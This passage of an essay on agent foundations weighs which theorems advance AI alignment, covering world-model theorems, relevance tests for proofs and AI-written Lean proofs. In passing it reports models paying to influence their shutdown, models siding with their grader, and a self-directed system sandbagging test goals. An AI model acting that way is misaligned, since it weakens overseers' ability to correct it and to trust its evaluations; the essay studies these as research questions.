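Cifuentes calls this counterintuitive and explains it. After its first move, an agent can satisfy the test goals by wandering at random, so it only has to judge which count is more likely. It may even achieve a goal without knowing it. If the goals instead concerned what the agent observes, and everything looked the same, an optimal agent wouldn't need to know any of the probabilities. Cifuentes adds that the result might also fail if the agent had to finish quickly. The test goals therefore measure whether an agent knows the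 probabilities more than whether it can navigate.

*What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) assumes, more realistically, that the agent does well on average over the test goals rather than on every one. If, for example, its success rate falls 2% short of the best possible on average, and each goal involves 10,000 attempts, the average error in the recovered probabilities is at most about 5 percentage points.

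Aran Nayebi also proves that agents that observe only part of their environment need memory. Suppose two histories end with the same observation, but one makes an event very likely and the other very unlikely. An agent that remembers both in the same way must bet badly after at least one of them. The result covers only distinctions that the tasks test. The method also can't recover what would have happened if the agent had acted differently on a particular occasion. For example, we can know that two medicines each cure half of all patients without knowing whether they cure the same patients.

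All of these agents can pursue many different goals. Harwood, Faustino and Altair (2026), in *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment*, consider the goals in the 2025 paper unnatural and ask how much a policy reveals if it is optimal for just one reward function. With *n* states and *m* actions, and every possible environment equally likely at the start, the answer is exactly

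*n* log₂ *m* bits.

An agent that chooses between two actions in each of three rooms has 2³ = 8 possible policies. Swapping the effects of the two actions in a room turns an environment where one policy is best into one where another is, so each policy is best in an eighth of the possible environments. Learning which policy is optimal therefore provides 3 bits. Fully describing such an environment takes 12 independent probabilities, and 3 bits can't specify even one of them precisely. An agent can be perfect at one task and still reveal very little about its world. Most of the strength of the 2025 theorem comes from the range of goals the agent must achieve.

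### How close this is to deep learning

These theorems seem closer to current AI than most of agent foundations. Löb's theorem is an obstacle for agents that act on proofs, and the first power-seeking theorem is about optimal policies, but nobody trains systems of either kind. The premise of a world-model theorem is about performance, which people can at least partly measure in any system. Extracting the world model also requires only the system's choices, so in principle it would work on a system whose weights are secret.

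However, I know of no one who has satisfied the premise for a large network.

 

Testing every goal up to a given depth is impossible for a large network. The proof uses only about *n* goals for each transition, but a language model's environment isn't specified by a finite list of states and transitions.

*Affordances Enable Partial World Modeling with LLMs* (Khetarpal, Comanici and colleagues, including Richens, 2026) comes closer to systems in use. It proves that an agent able to carry out a set of instructions in ordinary language must have a *partial* world model, covering the actions that are feasible in each situation. In experiments with a simulated robot arm that moves blocks on a table, the researchers used a language model to pick out feasible actions and predict their results. The robot searched fewer options and earned more reward than with a full world model. The experiments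 show that a language model's predictions can help a robot plan, but they are weaker evidence for the theorem, because the researchers asked the language model for predictions directly instead of recovering them from a capable agent's choices.

Looking inside networks gives better evidence that they use world models. Richens and Everitt cite a 2022 experiment by Kenneth Li and colleagues on a network trained to predict legal moves in the board game Othello. The network contained a representation of the board, and when the researchers altered this representation, the network's predictions changed to match.

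The theorems can't establish that an agent uses its world model. A robot could carry a table with one entry for each value of *k*, "right" up to 29 and "left" from 30 onwards. Anyone could read the 30% off the table, but the robot would have no way to use it to predict anything. Richens and colleagues acknowledge that they have proved only that the policy encodes a world model, not that the agent plans with it or knows what it contains.

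### What the results are for

Richens and colleagues argue that this matters for safety because many proposals for safe AI need an accurate model of the world, for instance to check a plan before an AI system carries it out. People may be unable to build such a model themselves, especially where AI systems already understand the subject better than they do. The theorem suggests that people could get the model from the AI system instead, and that the model improves as the system becomes more capable. Richens and Everitt add that formal definitions of harm and deception require causal models, which people could obtain in the same way. Harwood and colleagues hope that results of this kind will help people judge when to trust a system in unfamiliar conditions.

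The method is hard to use in practice because it requires so many questions. The test environment had 2,000 combinations of state, action and outcome, and finding the switching point for each among 100 values takes about seven questions, or 14,000 in total. A world described by 100 yes-or-no facts has about 10³⁰ states. Richens and colleagues leave more scalable methods to future work.

The guarantee is also weakest for rare events, which include most disasters. If an action has a one in 1,000 chance of causing an accident, the bound allows an error of about three in 1,000, even for a perfect agent with goals of depth 201. The agent may therefore act as if the accident could never happen. The theorem also assumes that the agent can always get from any state to any other, which excludes the traps that concern Kosoy, where one mistake does permanent harm.

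Another difficulty is that the experimenter has to list the states in advance. The approach therefore doesn't help with Soares's diamond problem, where the hard part was finding the carbon atoms in a model that uses its own concepts.

More seriously, the theorem assumes an agent that pursues whatever goal people give it. The experimenter supplies the goal, observes the policy and infers the world model. In alignment, people often most want to discover the agent's goal. A system with its own aims might do badly on the test goals on purpose, and its behavior would then reveal little about its world model. The method is therefore most reliable for agents that already follow instructions.

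The theorems may be more useful as a warning. Richens and colleagues note that an accurate world model is enough, in principle, to work out a good policy for any well-defined goal in the same environment. If so, developers can't make a general agent safe by training it only on harmless goals and hoping it never learns what it would need to pursue harmful ones.

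## Proposed tests for whether a theorem bears on alignment

A theorem can help developers by showing that a plan is bad or by giving them a method, and people who disagree about whether a theorem is progress often have different uses in mind. *Arguments about Highly Reliable Agent Designs as a Useful Path* (Rice and Manheim, 2022) sorts the arguments for HRAD into four cases, each of which implies a different kind of milestone.

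| Case | What HRAD should provide | What would count as a milestone |
|---|---|---|
| Incidental utility | Something useful for safety, whatever other researchers do | Any result that helps someone avoid a mistake |
| Deconfusion | A clearer understanding of reasoning and agency | A concept that resolves a puzzle, even without an exact theory |
| Precise specification | A theory exact enough to build at least one safe agent from scratch | A procedure that engineers can approximate on a real machine |
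| Prediction | A theory of roughly what any agent will do, however people built it | Correct forecasts about systems that nobody designed using the theory |

Incidental utility is the easiest case to defend, because it doesn't require HRAD to be more important than other safety research. Wei Dai made this case when he argued that decision theory helps people understand how a flawed decision procedure could make an AI system fail. People who make any of the other three cases think nobody can align smarter-than-human AI without this work.

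Rice and Manheim take the distinction between building and predicting from Abram Demski, and compare it to the difference between "there exists" and "for all" in logic. Let P(*x*) mean that people understand AI system *x* well enough to predict how it will act. Precise specification requires a theory that makes P(*x*) true for *some* advanced system, while prediction requires P(*x*) for *every* system, including neural networks that nobody understands. Rice and Manheim found nobody at MIRI who had argued for attempting prediction, though some critics, including Dewey, seem to have thought MIRI was doing so. John Wentworth does aim for prediction, and compares the theory he wants to statistical mechanics, which adds nothing in principle to quantum mechanics but lets physicists predict things they could never calculate directly from it.

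How much progress logical induction represents depends on the goal. For removing confusion, it is already a success, even though the algorithm is slow, because it shows how a reasoner can trust its future beliefs without paradox. For building an agent, speed matters a great deal, so the next milestone would be a fast approximation that keeps the good properties. To predict how trained models behave, researchers would need to know which ones behave like logical inductors, and no theorem establishes that.

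A researcher can easily defend a theorem by changing its stated purpose. They can present it as a step towards building safe agents and then, when someone points out that nobody can run the algorithm, say that the aim was only to reduce confusion. Reducing confusion is a reasonable aim, but Rice and Manheim report two objections to it. Rohin Shah argues that an imprecise theory is too many steps away from real AI systems to help align them. Richard Ngo points out that other research, such as work on machine learning safety, also reduces confusion.

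### Is there an exact theory of rationality?

Shah's objection matters less if an exact theory of reasoning is possible. According to the wiki page *Something like realism about rationality*, Ngo introduced the phrase "realism about rationality" in September 2018 for the view that intelligence is more like momentum than like evolutionary fitness. Physicists can define momentum with precise equations and prove things about it. Fitness is as important in biology, but no biologist can write a simple formula for a particular animal's fitness, because it depends on nearly everything about the animal and its surroundings.

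Someone who thinks intelligence is like momentum will expect to find an ideal decision theory, and will consider contradictory preferences a serious defect even if they never lead to a bad choice. Ngo originally doubted this view, partly because human minds and neural networks are both messy, but he has since moved much closer to it.

Demski replied that the case for MIRI's research didn't depend much on the answer. He thought that rationality was probably closer to fitness, but that biologists should still want a theory of evolution. Shah answered that someone who wants to know how antidepressants work should study animals that take them rather than what makes animals fit.

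Shah's main concern was how much people can build on a theory. A rough theory of management can directly improve a company. But a search engine depends on many layers of technology, starting with logic gates, and each layer has to be so reliable that people working on the next can forget about it. MIRI's theories would have to improve machine learning, which would then have to produce safe advanced AI, and Shah thought an imprecise theory couldn't support both steps. Someone replied that a layer can tolerate faults below it if its designers know how common the faults are, just as computers keep working when some transistors fail. This suggests asking whether anyone can estimate how wrong the theory is, which is a more practical question than whether rationality is "real".

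Ngo later restated the issue as whether intelligence still makes sense when taken to its limit. He thinks "perfect fitness" is incoherent, and "perfect rationality" might be too. If perfect rationality is incoherent, that would be a problem for theorems about agents with unlimited computing power, but less of one for logical induction, which Demski sees as a theory of how limited reasoners improve.

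Vanessa Kosoy thinks an exact theory of intelligence is possible. She argues that a fairly simple theory can describe which continents are possible on any planet, even though nobody expects a simple equation for the coastline of Africa. Similarly, a simple theory could cover all possible minds even if individual minds are messy. One commenter objected that algorithms tend to get more complicated as they get better, as with the faster methods for multiplying large matrices, which are much more complex than the schoolbook method. Kosoy answered that a theory could still define intelligence and predict how it depends on computing power, even if there is an endless series of better and more complicated programs.

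Such a theory would be a great achievement, but researchers might learn little from it about the few kinds of mind that companies train. Nobody knows whether it exists, so researchers need tests of relevance that don't depend on the answer.

### Which part of the system is the theorem about?

Jessica Taylor's distinction between top-level and subsystem reasoning matters for any theorem about learned systems. Top-level reasoning is reasoning that a system does in a way its designers understand. Subsystem reasoning is produced by the top level, and by default the designers don't understand it as an algorithm. AlphaGo's designers understand how it searches through possible moves and learns by playing against itself, but not how its neural network picks out promising moves.

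Taylor used the distinction to explain the main worry behind HRAD:

1. The first AI systems able to change the course of history will be good at predicting consequences and making plans.
2. By default, this ability will develop in a subsystem.
3. A planner that develops in this way will probably have a more or less random goal.
4. By default, therefore, these systems will have goals that conflict with people's interests.

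MIRI hoped to find the core of good planning and put it at the top level, where designers could understand it. Nate Soares stressed in reply that people might well build powerful AI without understanding this core, and that he would be less worried if they had to understand it first. Owen Cotton-Barratt was most sceptical of the first step. AlphaGo reasons about the consequences of moves but does not model the physical world, and he thought the first very powerful systems might reason about similarly narrow domains.

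In today's AI agents, designers understand the training algorithm and the software around the model, but much of the planning takes place inside the network. A theorem about the surrounding software may therefore leave out the part of the agent that matters for alignment. Suppose a warehouse robot always carries out the plan that a neural network scores highest. Someone could prove that the robot never chooses a plan with a lower score than another it considered. If the network has learned to score highest the plans that lock people out of the warehouse, the robot will lock them out even though the theorem is true.

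The Löbian obstacle concerns a rule that designers would have to write at the top level. The DReST reward also works at the top level, but its success depends on what it produces inside the network, so it needed experiments. World-model theorems assume only that the agent performs well, so they apply wherever its reasoning takes place.

### Did the problem come before the solution?

Eliezer Yudkowsky cared more about clear problems than about difficult proofs. In a passage that Rice and Manheim quote, he wrote that the benefit comes mainly from "posing understandable problems crisply enough so that people can see they are open". Stating a problem in advance also stops researchers from proving whatever they can and then deciding it was what they needed. Logical induction does well on the test of whether the problem was stated in advance, because earlier writers had proposed many of the properties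 it satisfies.

However, a clearly stated problem can be the wrong one to solve. Someone who wants a considerate household robot might define "considerate" as leaving every object where it was. Researchers could then prove theorems that exactly solve the problem as defined, but the robot would let a bath overflow rather than turn off the tap. A 2026 post, *agent foundations reminds me of continental philosophy*, raises the same worry about a real case. Andrew Critch wrote a series about boundaries, such as the one between an employee's work and private life. The post's author found the idea helpful but thought that Critch's later definition, which uses a concept from probability theory called a Markov blanket, might give false precision to something inherently approximate.

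The test can also miss a result's real importance. By this standard, Turing's 1936 paper counts only as progress on Hilbert's question in logic.

### Are the assumptions close enough to the truth?

Part of Thorstad's objection to shuffled reward functions was that they have little to do with how AI systems get their goals. An obvious test is to check a theorem's assumptions against trained systems. No real system will satisfy those assumptions exactly, so the conclusion must also hold when they are only roughly true.

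Suppose a theorem shows that an AI agent does no harm if it follows its instructions at every step of a task. Even an agent that follows them 99.9% of the time has only about a 37% chance (0.999^1000) of finishing a 1,000-step task without a mistake, so most of the time the theorem guarantees nothing. A theorem that limited the harm from each mistake would be much more useful, since this agent makes only one per task on average.

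In the DReST experiments, even the model that came closest to satisfying the theorem's main assumption usually paid to influence shutdown. World-model theorems do better because they state how much the error grows as the agent's performance gets worse. A commenter on an early version of Rice and Manheim's paper thought this was the main advantage of precise theories. The commenter argued that economists are better off with the false assumption that people are rational than with more accurate psychology, because they can at least begin to estimate how wrong that assumption is.

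Sometimes people discover a theorem's missing assumption only when they apply it to a familiar case. In AXRP's *Natural Abstractions with John Wentworth* (2022), Wentworth describes theorems that are supposed to show that a system maximises expected utility if it makes trades and nobody can pump money out of it. Financial markets seem to meet these conditions, so he tried to work out what a market's utility function would be. He then found a result showing that even an ideal market need not behave like a single utility-maximising agent.

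Market prices depend on who has the money. Suppose one trader mainly wants umbrellas and has bet on rain, while another mainly wants sunhats and has bet on sunshine. After a wet month the first trader is richer, so prices reflect the demand for umbrellas more than before. The market's "preferences" have changed, although nobody could have exploited it at any point.

This test is too strict for theorems that are meant to change AI systems. Thornley's condition, for example, did not hold for ordinary language models, and DReST is meant to make it hold. The test is also too lenient on its own, because a theorem can pass it without having a useful conclusion. For example, the theorem that a computer with finite memory has finitely many states applies to every AI system in use but doesn't help with alignment.

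### Does it rule out a design or suggest one?

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) rejects an algorithm if its researchers can think of any plausible story about how it would eventually fail. This lets them rule out most algorithms without building anything. ARC acknowledges that the test may also reject methods that work because of some structure in realistic machine learning models, but it is still a sensible test to use.

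Dovetail hopes theory can suggest designs too. *How theory can help AI safety* gives the example of bifurcation theory, which grew out of chaos theory. It can show how to stop a system from being chaotic, for instance by using a thicker fluid, and help calculate how large the change has to be. A similar theorem about AI might show developers which part of their training process to change and by how much.

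A result can pass this test by ruling out something nobody was going to build. The Löbian obstacle, for example, rules out certain agents that act only on proofs, but no leading AI company was planning to make them. Logical induction has so far failed the test because it hasn't changed how anyone designs an AI system. Someone who insists on this test has more or less rejected the argument from deconfusion already.

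### Do outsiders use it?

Rice and Manheim noted in 2022 that none of the academic disciplines related to HRAD had embraced or fully evaluated it. If people who don't share MIRI's worries found a theorem useful, that would be good evidence that it describes something real. But they would use it for their own purposes. For example, a theorem about learning people's preferences could be very popular with companies that want users to spend more time on their apps. Wei Dai stopped working on decision theory partly because it might make AI more capable, and by that reasoning wide use of a theorem could even be a bad sign.

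A lack of outside interest is also weak evidence. In a discussion about how to expand agent foundations, one researcher said that academics take up a problem only if it looks interesting and tractable, and if their existing methods seem likely to work on it. Another warned that newcomers might not know the standard difficulties, such as that training a model on a signal does not necessarily make that signal its goal. They could base a research programme on an idea that an inexperienced but well-read alignment researcher would know was flawed.

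### Would a safe system need it?

The post *Why Agent Foundations?* discusses the claim that nobody is likely to make much progress on alignment without first answering certain basic questions, such as how an agent can model a world bigger than itself. A commenter on the early version of Rice and Manheim's paper made this kind of claim more precise. Let R₁ be all the research that mainstream AI researchers will complete before they build artificial general intelligence (AGI), and let R₂ be the smallest amount of further research that would make it possible to align that AGI. The commenter proposed that safety researchers look for questions that are likely to be in R₂ and that they can start on now. Ideally, the answers would also help with the rest of R₂ without making AGI arrive sooner.

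This is a good way to avoid duplicating work that others will do anyway, but requiring the *smallest* amount is a problem when there are alternatives. If there are two possible bridges to an island, neither is strictly necessary, but someone still has to build one. A larger problem is that nobody knows what R₂ contains, so an imaginative researcher can argue that almost any theorem belongs in it.

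Kosoy suggested three more definite goals, in order of preference:

- *Plan A* is a mathematical definition of alignment, a practical algorithm, and a proof or other very strong evidence that the algorithm satisfies the definition.
- *Plan B* has the same definition, but the proof is about an impractical algorithm, and researchers have only informal arguments and experiments to suggest that a practical one is just as well aligned. Kosoy compares this to Q-learning, which has a proof that it converges, and deep Q-learning, which uses neural networks and had no such proof when Kosoy was writing.
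- *Plan C* is enough theory to describe every possible kind of failure rigorously, along with informal arguments that some algorithm avoids them.

Shah was more optimistic about work towards these plans than about HRAD, because the plans directly concern the AI system that people will eventually build. They also make it easier to see what is missing. For example, logical induction could be only part of an algorithm for Plan B, because it has no goals to align.

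Working backwards can also lead to a problem that has no neat solution. One critic objected that Soares's problem of writing a program that makes diamonds might have no compact answer, even though it may seem like a simpler version of alignment. Some people really do care about diamonds, though, so there must be something to learn from how they came to care.

*How theory can help AI safety* proposes a theorem that would test the argument that AI is dangerous. The theorem would establish how good or bad the future is likely to be if an AI system roughly maximises a utility function that doesn't quite match human values. Many researchers' beliefs about AI risk depend on the answer, but nobody has a theorem that supports one. Such a theorem would be useful even if it showed that small mismatches are harmless, because developers would then know how closely the utility function needs to match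 human values.

### Does it make a prediction that could fail?

*Alignment needs empirical evidence* (2022) argues that successful theories have generally needed a large base of evidence and constant contact with practice. It recommends creating and studying small, contained examples of problems such as deception in current models, then using the results to develop a theory that also applies to more powerful systems.

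A commenter under the post about continental philosophy had challenged the field in a similar way in a talk at a university in Tokyo. If these theories apply to every agent, the commenter argued, researchers should be able to ask whether ChatGPT uses logical induction internally, or whether Gemini updates its beliefs like an infra-Bayesian reasoner. The commenter complained that existing work mostly asks models what they would do in puzzles like Newcomb's problem, and that asking this doesn't require a mathematical theory of agency. They thought it would be just as interesting to find out why the mathematics doesn't help.

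There is a little evidence of this kind. In the comments on Altair's post, Cole Wyeth mentioned a result by Peter Bloem, who apparently found that models predict text better if they first train on data like Solomonoff's mixture of computable environments. Wyeth hadn't yet looked into it closely. Another commenter had imagined a stronger test, in which someone proves a surprising theorem about a class of agents that includes humans and then checks it on people.

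Researchers learn more from testing a surprising prediction. A theory of agency might correctly predict that a chess program will protect its queen, but anyone who plays chess could predict that too. The prediction behind DReST was much more informative because it was about a kind of choice that never appeared in the training data. Researchers learned from both its success and how far the models fell short of the theorem.

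### Objections to testing theories on current AI

Another commenter under the continental philosophy post ruled out experiments on superintelligence, as Altair had, and doubted that people could do useful ones even once it existed. The commenter thought that demanding quick results mainly encourages people to solve problems that don't matter, and would rather spend decades trying to invent a torch that shines through walls than map everything under the street lamps.

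Someone replied that many kinds of superintelligence are possible, and that current systems are evidence about which kind people will end up with. The commenter answered that AI might invent completely new kinds of AI. That possibility limits what experiments can show, but it is also a problem for theorists, since the new systems might not satisfy their assumptions either.

*‘Empiricism!’ as Anti-Epistemology* is a dialogue that argues against relying on past observations. A spokesperson for a pyramid scheme points out that everyone who invested has received 144% of their money back after two years, and tells people to ignore elaborate theories about why this might stop. The spokesperson also relies on a theory, that the future will be like the past. The dialogue is a good answer to anyone who thinks advanced AI will be safe because current models behave well. It is a weaker answer to someone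 who wants a theory to make testable predictions, because the theory that the business is a pyramid scheme predicts that an auditor would find the payments came from new investors.

Fernand0 attacks these tests most directly in *Toward a paradigm for agent foundations*, a 2026 series of posts. Fernand0 thinks it is meaningless to say that agent foundations needs more empirical grounding. If there is a self-contained theory of agency, experiments can't improve it, just as building a computer doesn't improve the theory of computation. If there isn't, people should do experiments on whatever real questions remain and stop calling them agent foundations.

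*Bunk in AF*, one of the posts, explains why the compromise sounds attractive. Alice, who believes in the field, and Bob, who doesn't, agree that some of the work is bunk and that data could make some of it more valuable. Bob thinks the whole field is confused and wants to rescue the useful parts by turning them into empirical research. Alice expects a young field to have failures and doesn't mind if some of them become useful research elsewhere.

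Fernand0 is right that experiments can't make a valid proof more valid. Fernand0 also accepts that empirical work could help identify which parts of the theory are worth pursuing, and says only that this would happen outside the field. The main question for a funder, or anyone else who wants to know which theorems are progress towards safe AI, is which parts those are.

A commenter similarly argued that a theory can be valid without data, but has to describe present-day examples of the alignment problem if people are going to use it to solve the problem. Fernand0 replied that this might not be necessary, because people might come to understand agents that are more powerful than today's but simpler in structure, and use them for protection against more complicated ones. That is possible, but it depends on whether engineers can build the simpler agents, which a theorem about their behavior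 wouldn't show.

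## What a proof signals when AI systems can write proofs

Until recently, readers of a published theorem could assume that it was probably true and that able people had worked hard on it and understood it. AI systems can now produce true theorems without anyone working hard on them or understanding them, so funders and hiring committees have to look for effort and understanding separately.

The change was quick. In May 2026, *Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search* (Chaudhuri et al., 2026) reported that an AI agent had settled 9 of 353 open problems posed by Paul Erdős, for a few hundred dollars each. On 6 October, OpenAI released 722 papers with new results in many areas of mathematics. Its models spent an average of three hours on each result, according to the mathematician Benjamin Friedman's *Human skepticism and formal verification* (2026).

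### Is the theorem true?

AI can make it easier to establish that a proof is correct, because AI systems can write proofs in Lean, a programming language in which a computer checks every step. In November OpenAI released a proof that the exponent of matrix multiplication is exactly 9/4, meaning that multiplying two large *n*-by-*n* grids of numbers takes about *n*^2.25 arithmetic operations and no method can do substantially better. Many researchers had expected the exponent to be 2. The paper is 111 pages long, but OpenAI also proved the result in Lean. *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* (Maier, 2026) describes the file that states the Lean theorem as short and readable. The website Go Check Yourself then rebuilt the Lean proof and confirmed it with two different checking programs (*GCY's audit of OpenAI's ω = 9/4 & element distinctness circuit bridge*,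 2026).

Someone still has to read the statement that the Lean code proves. The paper's main theorem covers methods that use division, for example, and the Lean version doesn't. That makes little difference to the exponent, but other gaps are larger. According to a passage from the Lean blog Xena that theHigherGeometer (2026) quotes, 290 of OpenAI's October results came with Lean code, and in about 38 of them the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem. One paper proves Lech's conjecture, an algebra problem open since 1960, but its code proves only a lesser result from the same paper. OpenAI hadn't claimed otherwise, but a reader who knew only that the paper came with Lean code could easily assume that the code proved the conjecture.

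Liehr, Muñoz-Lahoz and Taylor warn in *A Beginner's Guide on How to Autoformalize Mathematics in Lean* that a Lean certificate shows that a conclusion follows from its assumptions, but not that the statement "means what you think it means". This is a bigger problem in alignment because "corrigible agent" has no agreed definition, unlike "matrix multiplication".

Suppose someone asks an AI system to prove in Lean that a robot never enters room A, and the code mistakenly requires the robot's chance of slipping to be both 10% and 20%. No robot satisfies this, so Lean will accept a proof that every such robot stays out of A, and also a proof that every such robot goes in. One way to catch the mistake is to ask for an example that satisfies all the assumptions. Go Check Yourself did something similar for a lower bound in OpenAI's proof, to make sure the bound wasn't true merely because it applied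 to nothing. *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), the Xena post, recommends testing AI-written Lean code before trusting it, and notes that in many cases, including OpenAI's October papers, nobody had yet done so systematically.

Friedman objects that believing a theorem because Lean accepts it is still an appeal to authority, and that he doesn't know a result is true until he has studied it himself. That is a reasonable standard for knowledge, but a funder who can't follow the proof has to rely on some authority, and Lean is a better one than most on whether each step is valid. OpenAI has withdrawn three of its October papers because of a sign error, and none of them had been checked in Lean.

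Easier checking could help with human proofs too. In *Autoformalization is now very easy*, the mathematician Scott Armstrong (2026) describes translating a 145-page paper of his own into Lean in about 36 hours. Liehr and colleagues give a basic set of prompts for translating papers of up to 150 pages, provided the papers rely only on their own arguments and Lean's standard library. In 2016, one of Open Philanthropy's reviewers couldn't establish whether the results in a MIRI paper were valid. Today its authors could probably settle that in a few days.

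### Did able people work hard on it?

An AI-written proof is poor evidence of a researcher's ability. In *How Will We Judge?*, Fortnow (2026) asks whether computer science departments will end up rewarding good prompting and access to the more expensive models. Authors can disclose how they used AI, but Fortnow expects them to word these disclosures carefully, and perhaps misleadingly, once their careers depend on it.

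STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, changed its rules for 2027 because of AI. STOC's *Explaining the New Policies* says that people can now solve or make progress on important open problems without understanding them or why anyone studies them. The conference received about 800 submissions in each of the previous two years. For 2027 it limited each author to five papers. It expected 1,200 to 1,600 submissions, or perhaps many more without new rules. STOC's public list shows 1,665.

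People used to consider difficulty when judging agent foundations research, too. Open Philanthropy, for example, compared MIRI's output with a graduate student's. That comparison is much less useful if an AI system could produce similar theorems in an afternoon.

Older theorems still provide this evidence. Fortnow quotes a statement by a group of theory faculty who want hiring committees to consider any number of a candidate's works from before July 2026, but at most three from then on. Logical induction and Thornley's three theorems predate that cutoff. Alignment funders may also lose less than universities, because the difficulty of a proof was never much evidence that the theorem would make AI safer. Yudkowsky even took hard-looking proofs as a sign that MIRI was still confused.

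### Does anyone understand it?

The new rules are meant to test understanding directly. Each STOC submission needs a 20- to 30-minute video in which at least one author appears and explains the work. STOC's *Author Video Instructions* allow reviewers to reject even a technically strong paper because of a poor talk. The faculty statement calls for hiring committees to test candidates' understanding more thoroughly, for instance with a blackboard talk.

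*The New STOC Rules for the AI Era* (2026), a post on the blog Computational Complexity, raises the concern that the videos will disadvantage non-native English speakers. It also points out that an AI system could generate a video of an author explaining the paper, although this would be too expensive for now. A live conversation seems a better test, since an expert can ask questions that the author hasn't prepared for.

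There are already signs that AI systems are writing proofs faster than people can understand them. Gasarch (2026), in *AI, Math, the document-drop. Non-Tech Thoughts*, found that most of the October papers were hard to read, even for experts. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI's AI Quietly Solved a 1970s Maths Problem*, reports that two outside mathematicians read the matrix multiplication paper and found another important result in it that nobody at OpenAI had noticed. The paper proves that the size of a circuit that tells whether all the items in a list are different must grow faster than the length of the list, which nobody had shown before for a problem of this kind.

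The computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026), in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT*, assumes that proofs released by OpenAI and Anthropic are correct unless there is evidence against them, but thinks that people may need years to understand them. Some people have needed only weeks. One of the October papers proved the Unique Games Conjecture, a famous claim about which problems are hard to solve even approximately. Aaronson reports in *Archive for the 'Complexity' Category* that by early November Dana Moshkovitz had studied the proof with other leading experts and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, and had given two well-received talks on it. Shpilka (2026), in *Exposition of OpenAI's Matrix Multiplication in Exponent 9/4 (and an explicit algorithm)*, explained the faster multiplication method within a month of its release. AI can also help explain proofs. Gasarch mentions that Claude produced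 a better-written version of the Unique Games proof when Fortnow asked for one.

How much it matters whether people understand a theorem depends on what the theorem is for. A fast algorithm is useful even if nobody knows why it is fast, but a theorem that nobody understands doesn't help researchers who want agent foundations to make people less confused about agency.

Safety guarantees fall in between, because someone has to understand what was proved but not necessarily the proof. People who relied on Fallenstein and Kumar's self-updating operating system would have to understand exactly what "safe" meant and what the proof assumed. They could leave the proof to a computer, as Fallenstein and Kumar already did in part.

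### AI in agent foundations research

Public reports of AI helping with agent foundations are still few, and the results are mixed. In *AI for Agent Foundations etc.?*, posted on the forum LessWrong, someone asked what progress people had made using AI this way. They hoped that AI systems could look for insights and explain them to skilled people, as well as prove theorems.

The most detailed reply came from a researcher who apparently works with David Lorell. The two tried to hand work to language models about once a day. They found the models most useful as a better search engine, when somebody had already proved the fact they needed. Occasionally a model could combine several such facts into a technically dense but conceptually simple proof. For anything novel, the researcher found the models "almost always useless", because they strung together relevant-sounding words that made no sense.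 The models had become much more helpful with code, including simple experiments, but the researcher still thought Claude Code had mediocre taste.

Those judgements mostly concern models that are now out of date. When someone later asked about newer models, including Anthropic's Claude Fable, the answer was that they were definitely better at what earlier models could do fairly well, but that it was too early to say whether they were better at new theory. The person who asked hadn't noticed a significant difference, but admitted to having become lazy about testing.

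GPT-6 Astra improved Kosoy and Pathak's regret bound, a clear success that took more than a search for known facts. But the researchers had already defined the problem and found an algorithm that worked, and the new bound was obviously better.

*Exploring Intrapersonal Game Theory* (2026), a post by a researcher whom Richard Ngo mentored, models self-sabotage as a game people play against their future selves and proposes new definitions of equilibrium for such games. According to the post, its mathematics was developed "with substantial AI assistance". Its success is harder to judge because its value depends mainly on whether the definitions are good.

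### Faster progress or more to read?

Optimists can argue that researchers will find bad definitions sooner when AI systems can write proofs. Agent foundations researchers often learn that a definition is wrong by finding an absurd consequence, which can take a long time. Wentworth and Petersen, for example, ended their discussion of incomplete preferences without working through the kind of case that worried Wentworth. A researcher could now give an AI system the definitions and ask it either to prove that the agent never tampers with its shutdown button or to find a case where it does. Either result would be useful, and an early counterexample could save the researcher a year of work on the wrong definition.

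Pessimists can point to STOC. At one working day per paper, a specialist would need nearly three years to read OpenAI's 722 papers. Agent foundations has far fewer specialists than mathematics, and they could easily spend all their time reading correct theorems about agents that nobody will build.

Both could happen, because researchers can use the same tools in different ways. A researcher who asks an AI system to find a counterexample to a definition needs to read only the counterexample, while one who asks for as many theorems as possible leaves the hard part to readers. Funders will probably get more of the first kind of work if they stop rewarding researchers for the number of theorems they prove, as the faculty statement asks hiring committees to do.

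### Will people still choose the definitions?

If AI systems make proofs easy to produce, choosing what to prove may become the scarce skill. In *The fall of the theorem economy*, Bessis (2026) describes a theorem from his own work in algebra that he considers his second best but calls "shockingly easy to prove", since the proof takes only a few pages once the preliminaries are right. Anyone who judged the theorem by the difficulty of its proof would have missed its value. Resolution similarly suggests that choosing good definitions may be the hardest part of mathematics.

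An informal experiment gives some evidence that people still contribute something important. An internal Anthropic model refuted two well-known conjectures about how fast certain algorithms can be, and a complexity theorist recognised the approach. The theorist and a student had tried it without success, and the student had written up the attempts in 2023. Given those notes and two published papers, two of Anthropic's public models each refuted a closely related conjecture in less than half an hour. Without the notes, neither managed it in three attempts.

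The public models needed a person to tell them which approach to take. But the internal model had apparently found the same approach without the notes, so people's advantage in choosing the approach may not last.

AI systems can also invent concepts. OpenAI's matrix multiplication proof assigns a "price" to tensors (grids of numbers with any number of dimensions). This price behaves like a distance, and much of the argument depends on it. But the concept had a clear test, because it had to help prove something about an exponent that mathematicians had defined decades earlier. Researchers can train AI systems on tests like that.

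A definition of corrigibility has no such test. If an AI system proposes a definition, the obvious way to score it is to ask researchers whether they find it convincing, and a system trained this way might learn to produce definitions that are convincing but wrong. The experiments on o3, in which later versions sided more often with their grader, make this a realistic worry.

People can find bad definitions convincing, but it is often easier to recognise a bad consequence than a good definition. For example, people can see that a robot shouldn't let the bath overflow without having a theory of considerateness. AI systems could therefore propose many definitions and search for the worst consequences of each, and people could judge those consequences. This would catch mistakes that people recognise once they see them. It would work less well for agents much more capable than people, whose plans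 might look harmless to everyone who checked them.
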